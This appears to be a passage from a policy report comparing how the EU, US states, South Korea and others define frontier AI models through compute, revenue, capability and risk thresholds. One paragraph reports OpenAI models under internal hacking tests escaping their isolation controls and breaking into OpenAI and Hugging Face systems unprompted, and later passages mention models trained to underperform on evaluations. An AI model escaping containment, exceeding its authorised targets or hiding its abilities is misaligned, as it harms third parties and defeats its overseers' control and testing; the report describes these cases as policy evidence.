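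Large frontier developers in New York must also file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, which must publish a list of the filers. The list will show outsiders which companies consider themselves covered, which they cannot yet see in the EU. The consolidated statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration had already begun by mid-November, according to the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

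Both state laws are unclear about whether they cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The compute total includes the original training run, so the fine-tuned version also seems to be a frontier model. But the laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and a company that only adds a little fine-tuning does not meet that definition. This wording probably excludes most downstream developers. However, neither law has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

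### Federal law in December 2026

No federal law in force appears to define a general class of advanced models and put duties on their developers. In March 2026, Cooley described the two state laws as filling a gap left by Congress and reported that the White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have overridden them or adopted its own definition.

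The US federal government also has other ways to deal with particular models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that a senior South Korean official cited a US export control imposed in June on one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and warned that such controls could return at any time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, but by agreement with developers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Neither practice gives companies a general test to apply to their own models.

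### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The president had signed its Enforcement Decree the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The safety duties for the most advanced AI apply only if three conditions are all met, as Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, explains:

- The cumulative compute used for training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
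- The AI uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have a widespread and significant effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

South Korea's government had the American figure in mind when it chose 10^26 operations as its threshold. Some English summaries, including Eichen's, give the number in operations per second, but this must be a mistake, because the decree's threshold is for total operations. South Korea also regulates "high-impact AI", meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare or lending. This category is unrelated to the "high-impact capabilities" in the EU's definition of systemic risk, despite the similar name.

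The additional conditions make the Korean rule narrower than California's. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model in California however old it becomes, while the Korean rule probably stops covering it once its technology is no longer state of the art. This avoids regulating outdated models, but developers cannot determine whether a model is covered from its training compute alone. They also have to judge whether its technology is state of the art and how it might affect the public.

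Accounts have differed on how the conditions combine. The law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* described the September 2025 drafts as covering systems above the compute threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* summarised a version of the draft decree in which a system had to pass the compute threshold and also meet criteria set by the science minister. This stricter reading is consistent with accounts of the final rules by Eichen and by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

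Much of the detail was still unsettled in August 2026, when the science ministry was consulting on a notice about how to comply. BSA's response, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), asked the ministry to wait. A government study group was already reviewing the Act, and BSA expected it to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or systems.

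The draft notice counts all training-related compute, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets a developer leave out compute that did not substantially contribute to the AI's performance, without defining a substantial contribution. According to Baker Botts, the earlier draft guidelines included three ways to measure the total: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. Two developers could therefore follow the rules in good faith and reach different totals for similar training runs.

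BSA also objects to the rule for companies that modify a model. A company whose changes bring a model within the conditions takes on all the safety duties, including those for training that it did not do and may know little about. The original developer might have no such duties, because its own model was below the threshold. BSA has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but this complaint is reasonable. The EU avoids part of the problem in its ordinary tier by requiring a modifier to document only its own changes.

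The ministry's guidelines give examples of substantial modification, including changes to the architecture, fine-tuning that alters what the AI is for or how risky it is, and deployment in a way that expands its use. Another example in Eichen is "retaining" at least a third of the parameters, which is presumably a misprint for "retraining". On that reading, South Korea and the EU both use the fraction of one third but apply it to different things. A company that fine-tunes all of a model's parameters on a small dataset passes the Korean mark easily, yet it may have used only 1% of the original compute, far below the EU's. (Under either law the modified model must still meet the other conditions for coverage.)

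The number of models South Korea covers is unclear. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model from any country met the standard yet, although the government expected some to appear. Fines are modest, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry promised not to impose any for a year, though it can order companies to correct violations in the meantime.

According to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, a National Assembly bill of 3 August 2026 would instead let the state designate high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act in about six weeks.

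### Twenty middle powers

Numerical thresholds are rare elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions that have some influence over AI but no frontier AI company. They selected them using published estimates of training compute and California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less compute than the threshold. The sample also included the EU as a whole, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

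In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, regulatory guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions. They worked from the original texts instead of summaries, recorded when a completed search found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 relevant documents, of which 42 defined general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. Every jurisdiction except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had at least one definition.

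In 15 of those 17 jurisdictions, a model is covered if it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical trigger and allow the authorities to designate models. In most of these jurisdictions, a developer therefore has to decide whether phrases such as "generative AI" describe its product, rather than do a calculation.

Most of the definitions also have little legal effect. Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the sample define the class: the EU AI Act, the Korean Act and its decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. The Australian standard applies to suppliers of internet services and the Brazilian resolution to courts, so neither puts its risk-assessment duties on the company that trains a model. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil had proposed mandatory risk assessments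 for AI providers but not enacted them by the end of July. 김 reported in November that Australia was moving towards a law on risk assessment and incident reporting.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions to cover a range of regions and circumstances, so their percentages do not describe the world as a whole. They also based their idea of general-purpose AI partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions include all six features they looked for. Their reliance on the Act matters less for the finding about numerical triggers, since a text either contains one or does not. However, the researchers did not have a strong command of Korean and relied partly on AI-assisted translation for South Korea's laws.

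### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has six definitions in the study, as many as any other jurisdiction, but none is in binding law, so developers have no British threshold to check. Much of British policy assigns work to public bodies instead of developers. The UK accounts for about a third of the provisions in the sample that make a public authority responsible for assessing systemic risk. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but by agreement, as in the United States.

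China's binding rules depend on how a company offers its AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they can cover a chatbot built on a small model but not a far more capable model that a company uses only internally. No Chinese rule in force appears to set a compute threshold for extra duties.

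### The Hiroshima and Seoul definitions

The main international commitments do not set a numerical threshold either. The G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct, published in October 2023, is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including leading foundation models and generative AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Hiroshima process was the first multilateral initiative to set its scope by capability. But the code has no test for "most advanced", and because it covers both models and systems, it could plausibly cover a company that builds a product on another developer's model.

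The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, define frontier AI as "highly capable" general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Naver from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. The wording is close to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, but the EU adds a compute presumption and a regulator that can overrule a provider. Each signatory to the Seoul commitments decides for itself which of its models they cover.

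The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to make the comparison more exact without using compute. Rijo quotes its definition, which requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities. A new model can therefore qualify even if it is some way behind the current leader. However, its developer cannot be sure that it qualifies until it is ready to test, and the result may depend on which benchmarks the developer chooses.

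The table compares these rules as they stood in early December 2026. For the EU, it shows only the systemic-risk tier.

| Framework | Term | Measure | Number | Developer test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPAI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed from training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Binding |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Binding |
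| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-performance AI | Training compute, state of the art and potential impact | At least 10^26 FLOP | None | Binding, with a one-year grace period for fines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | Training compute, for reporting | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
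| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI service | Availability to the public | None | None | Binding |
| United Kingdom | Several | Written descriptions | None | None | Guidance only |
| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Most advanced AI systems | Relative capability | None | None | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier AI | Relative capability | None | Applies to companies that signed | Voluntary |

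### Three invented models

Three hypothetical language models show how much the results can vary. Each is its developer's only model, and each developer sells access to it in the EU, California and New York, keeps the weights private and has no affiliates. The New York results apply from 1 January 2027.

Model A took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its developer has annual revenue of $20 million. In the EU, it is a GPAI model in the ordinary tier because its training compute was 20 times the Commission's indicative criterion but only a fifth of the upper-tier threshold. Neither California nor New York covers it, because it used only 2% of the compute needed to be a frontier model in either state.

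Model B was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer has revenue of $2 billion. In the EU it is in the upper tier, unless the Commission accepts that it is an exception. California and New York do not cover it. The developer's revenue is above the $500 million threshold in the state laws, but that test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model or are training one. If the developer later used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer would go directly from no duties under the state laws to the full set.

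Model C was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has revenue of $200 million. It is in the EU's upper tier, with the same duties as Model B. In California and New York it is a frontier model, but its developer has too little revenue to be a large frontier developer, so only the basic duties apply. If a company with revenue of $400 million took control of the developer, their combined revenue of $600 million would trigger the full duties.

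New York's original law would probably have treated C's developer as large. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 50% of their peak speed, as in the Commission's example, the training would take about 170 million chip-hours:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 1.7 × 10^8

At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $340 million, well above the $100 million in the original spending test. Newer chips would reduce the cost, but it would have to fall by more than two-thirds to drop below $100 million. New York copied California's revenue test, which made the two laws easier to follow together but reduced the duties on companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much.

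South Korea would exclude A and B because they fall below its compute threshold. C meets the threshold, but whether the Korean rules cover it also depends on how advanced its technology is and what effects it could have. Compute and revenue figures are not enough to determine either.

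## How well does training compute identify the models that need extra rules?

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm it might cause, so a compute threshold works well only if these rise with training compute, and that relationship has weakened. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea therefore miss some very capable models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 should miss fewer, but it also covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

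### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler set out most of the arguments that supporters of compute thresholds still use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous. Developers can quantify compute early, and other people can check it. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute was the best available way to find models that deserve scrutiny, but that it should not alone determine which safeguards a model needs. *Frontier AI Regulation* had considered using compute to identify models for scrutiny a year earlier.

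Timing is probably the most important of these advantages, because by the time a regulator had test results from a finished model, the developer might already be using it internally.

A regulator with the power to demand records can check a reported training compute total against chip-hours and cloud bills. Other outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as the model's price and speed.

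Those outside estimates can be badly wrong. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the December disclosure, he thought several of them had probably used less than 10^26. In a similar case from early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, said in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that Anthropic had contacted him after he published an article and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

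A high compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, which few small companies can afford. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that this threshold and a $500 million revenue test give the law "a clear and narrow scope", although it also wants a better definition of frontier models. At the same prices, 10^25 FLOP costs only about $11 million, which many start-ups can raise, so a threshold at that level needs a revenue test or something similar to spare them.

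### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. No newer count of that kind appears to be public, but the total must have grown considerably, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months. Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% confidence in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

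Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first to do so. Kumar and Manning expected between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. Their forecast may be too high, because they made it before Anthropic showed that a company could keep advancing the frontier with smaller training runs.

All of these figures rely on estimates of training compute for developers that don't disclose it. The 10^25 count is probably more reliable than the 10^26 count, because many leading models are far enough above 10^25 to exceed it even if their estimates were three times too high. An error of that size could easily move a model across the 10^26 threshold.

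### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, using better data, architectures and training methods. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that this makes the relationship between compute and risk too unstable for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual rule, the two models' training compute was:

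Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model had used about a fifth of the compute.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued for three years after Executive Order 14110, a developer could have matched the performance of a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The halving time could plausibly be from 5 to 14 months, which would put the three-year figure between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

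Even as training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold can reasonably be defended as a way to find the leading models, but the defence works less well for finding dangerous ones. The usual argument is that efficiency gains help every developer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a company with a lot of compute can use the same gains to build a better model, so the largest training runs would continue to produce the most capable models. However, a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor builds a more capable one.

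Lowering the threshold over time would cover dangerous models trained with less compute, but it would also cover more harmless ones. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that even a fixed threshold covers more models each year, because computing power improves and companies keep investing. A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow, covering ordinary models from companies that train inefficiently and missing advanced ones from companies that train efficiently.

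### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence that this is happening comes from two of Anthropic's co-founders. Sam McCandlish disclosed on social media that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used much less. The same day, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both statements, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single training run.

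Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But much of this work is spread across many separate runs, and the legal thresholds apply to the total for one model, so a company could have one of the world's largest computing budgets and release models that fall below the threshold.

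Anthropic did not name the models below 10^26 or give a figure for any of them. Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and thinks the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26. If so, the threshold would still cover the models that matter most. According to backslashN, McCandlish said the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the totals also include compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU would count if the data were private.

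California's law may still cover Anthropic as a company, despite the disclosure. If even one of its models exceeds 10^26, Anthropic is a frontier developer and, because of its revenue, must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a public report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic could release models below the threshold without one.

### The proposal to lower the threshold

Anthropic wants the threshold for large developers to be 10^25 instead. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report on McCandlish's post, reports that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended the lower figure since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures.

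David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He argued that its 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about compute, since $11 million is not much for a well-funded start-up and the price is likely to fall. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If the bill has a revenue test like California's, it would not cover most start-ups, however much compute they used.

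McCandlish's main example of what the higher threshold misses is a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards, when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply.

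McCandlish blames the reliance on 10^26 for this gap, according to IT之家. OpenAI does not appear to have published the compute behind the models involved, so outsiders can't easily check this. The gap may also come from SB 53's reporting rules, which require developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's other categories of reportable incident are narrow too, so a break-in that hurt nobody might have gone unreported even with a threshold of 10^25. The incident is a good argument for revising California's law, but weaker evidence for any particular compute threshold.

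### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a new round of pre-training. Kaplan compared models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and on an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
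|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored below both o1 and o3. Scores differed less among Anthropic's models with the same loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

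Kaplan used these results to criticise pre-training loss, and they are less direct evidence against training compute. California and the EU both include reinforcement learning in a model's total, so a developer cannot avoid a threshold by moving work to that stage. But the laws give every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning might transform what the model can do, but it adds less than 6% to the total, and the model stays below 10^25. If developers come to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total will better reflect the effect of reinforcement learning.

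### Compute spent at the time of use

A model can also perform better when it has more time to work on a problem. In 2024, OpenAI showed that o1 answered more questions correctly when it could reason for longer. The compute used for this reasoning does not count as training compute.

Training compute is a poor measure of the computation used to answer a request, which can increase a thousandfold and still be tiny compared with training. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 floating-point operations (FLOP) to produce each token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^17. If the model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a user could run the longer task roughly 60 million times before matching that figure.

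Training compute still gives some idea of what a model can do, because extra reasoning helps a well-trained model much more than a poor one. The user must also pay for that reasoning every time. A second threshold, based on use, would be awkward to apply because a developer cannot know in advance how long each customer will run its model. It makes more sense for evaluators to give a model plenty of time and tools when they test it, although they can only do that once something has brought the model to their attention.

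### Distillation

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability for far less training compute. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then distils it into a smaller model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent exceeds every threshold discussed so far, but the smaller model falls below them all because the EU doesn't count the parent's training compute and New York removed its rule on distilled models before the law took effect.

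This may matter less when one company makes both models, since it will already have assessed the parent, and the smaller model usually has weaker versions of the same abilities. But the company may restrict access to the parent and publish the smaller model's weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released. A different company might also train a model on the parent's outputs without knowing the results of the original tests.

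Anthropic's disclosure may itself involve distillation, since Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, a total below 10^26 for Opus 4.8 would leave out much of the compute that made it so capable. Counting all of the larger model's compute would include what was left out, but the same rule would also cover very small models that learned only a narrow skill from a large one. New York's law, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, limited this problem by covering a distilled model only if its own compute had cost more than $5 million.

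### Gaming the threshold

A developer that wants to avoid extra duties could stop training before it reaches the threshold. In the past this would have meant accepting a worse model, which made a compute threshold fairly hard to evade. If Kaplan is right that a company can stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP per run, stopping early now reduces model quality much less. A low total is not evidence of avoidance, because efficient training also has commercial benefits and no developer appears to have admitted holding a model below a threshold to avoid the duties.

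Companies could also try to avoid a threshold by splitting the training between them. One could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sell the weights to another, which trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but each company could argue that it never used enough compute to be a frontier developer in California. The EU's method is harder to avoid this way because anyone starting from existing weights must count the compute that produced them.

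Developers can also choose favourable assumptions when they estimate compute. The EU's 30% margin leaves some room for this near the threshold. Records of chips and running time limit how much a company can understate its total, at least if a regulator asks for them. A compute total is still harder to fake than a benchmark score, which a developer can lower by training the model to fail particular questions.

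### ESM3

Compute is least useful for comparing models that do different things. One example is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies what they know of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and ESM3 fills in the rest, so it can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

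Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should put its strictest duties on models like ESM3. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. Modest help with several steps can greatly increase an attacker's overall chance of success. For example, if an attacker had a 20% chance of success at each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four would be 0.16%. Raising the chance at each step to 30% would increase the overall chance to 0.81%, about five times as high.

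Those percentages are only an illustration, and Qureshi and colleagues did not measure how much ESM3 helps anyone. They describe their ratings as subjective and acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access remains difficult. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. They do not discuss EvolutionaryScale's removal of viral sequences from the open version's training data. Their evidence supports asking the developer for a risk assessment, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous.

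The European Commission could designate ESM3 as having systemic risk under Annex XIII, even though its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, but it would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model). The designation has some support in the text, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider, and a recital lists easier access to weapons among the systemic risks.

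The first step, deciding whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, is much harder. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, was trained by self-supervision, and can perform several tasks, including predicting a protein's structure and finding a sequence that would fold into a given shape. Other software can build on its results. These features support classifying it as general-purpose, but the Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. ESM3 accepts keywords for a protein's function but does not generate language, images or video, so it falls outside the Commission's indicative criterion, as do models built to simulate physical systems.

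The Commission's reading seems more natural. All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and if variety within a single field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms might also be general-purpose. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this could refer to a language model that also reads DNA. Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

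They also seem to have attached a compute figure to the wrong version of the model. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest one, trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual rule gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through its training data to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The 98-billion-parameter version would need only two or three, so the figure is almost certainly for that version. The small model is probably well below the Commission's 10^23 criterion, rather than ten times above it as the figure would imply.

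This makes ESM3 an even harder case for compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 for biological models would have covered the large version, which sits behind safety filters, but not the small one, which anyone can download. A threshold low enough to include the small version would also cover many harmless research models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest broadening the Commission's guidelines to include models that are versatile within one field, or amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a risky model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longer, but it fits the problem better because it would not require classifying a protein model as general-purpose.

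### Using compute only to select models for examination

Many of these objections are weaker if crossing a threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute would determine which developers have to notify a regulator and test their models, and the test results would help determine the safeguards. The developer of a harmless model that crossed the threshold would have to spend some time on tests and paperwork, but would not have to maintain expensive protections indefinitely.

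Hooker's criticism still applies to such a filter if it selects the wrong models. Regulators can exempt a model from the rules after examining it, but they can't examine one they never hear about. A fairly low threshold therefore makes sense, as does giving regulators a way to add models below it. The EU has both features, although providers must meet the full duties while they argue for an exception. California has a higher threshold and no power to designate individual models, so its frontier rules don't cover a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

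A low threshold also creates more work for regulators such as the EU's small evaluation unit. California is considering sharing that work with outside organisations. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the state adopts standards that broad, a compute threshold could still help decide which models to test first.

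## What else could a shared threshold measure?

A law could use quantities other than compute to pick out models for extra attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on whether they measure the developer, the cost of development, the model itself or the model's effects once people use it. Training compute counts as a cost because it measures the resources used to develop a model.

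Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A state that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse has more reason to test models for dangerous abilities. But the criterion that best fits the purpose may be hard to measure, become known too late, or be invisible to outsiders. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, they warn that a policy may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

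| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the result | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue or research spending | At the end of the accounting period, with forecasts before that | Auditors and regulators, from the accounts | Move income or work to another company |
| Cost of development | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Regulators, from chip records and cloud bills | Split the training or choose favourable assumptions |
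| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training, or late in it | Anyone with enough access to repeat the test | Make the model underperform |
| Effects in use | Number of business users | After release | Whoever hosts the model, and often nobody if users download it | Supply users through resellers |

Some laws in other fields already set thresholds based on use, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For foundation models, a user count comes too late to influence how a developer selects training data or protects a model during training. It also excludes a powerful model that a company uses only internally, and does not distinguish a million people asking for recipes from a million employers screening job applicants. A user count works better as an additional criterion for regulation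 than as the only one, which is roughly how the EU uses its figure of 10,000 business users.

### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, extra duties or measures apply once a model can do specified things. For example, a government could cover any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Capabilities are much closer than compute to what legislators worry about, and an outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat a capability test.

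Among the comparisons Bommasani and colleagues draw is the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. That rule works because laboratories agree on how to measure lead. Evaluators of AI models have no such agreement, and small differences in method can change a result completely. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. With one attempt it falls short of a 50% threshold. With five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

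1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

An agreed capability threshold has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model can use. It also has to account for measurement error. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark results into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, the model would fall below it on the best estimate, but its true score could easily be above it. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers a model when only the upper end of its range passes the threshold.

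A combined score has another weakness: a model with a modest overall score might still be very good at one dangerous task. Separate thresholds for separate dangers avoid this, and developers have mostly used them in their own safety frameworks. At the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a session on thresholds with AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants observed that companies often set capability thresholds for the same few areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and models acting autonomously. They warned against applying one standard of proof to all of these, because autonomous AI lacks the long record that exists for cybercrime.

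Evaluators can also look for signs that a developer has trained a model to do badly on the test, for instance by training it further to see whether hidden abilities reappear. This work requires deep access to the model and a lot of time, so it is hard to run capability tests on every model, though not on a short list.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that such a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

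The best-known precedent for risk thresholds comes from aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, this allows one such failure per century on average. Engineers cannot confirm a rate that low by observing flights alone, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

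Very little of this carries over to AI. Participants in the OECD session pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have a short record of incidents, and that their possible harms are hard to list because the models are general-purpose. There is also no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. A regulator could count requests, users or days of work by an AI agent, and each would give a different rate. The multiplication above is also valid only if failures are independent, but an attacker who finds one way past a model's safeguards will use it again and tell other people.

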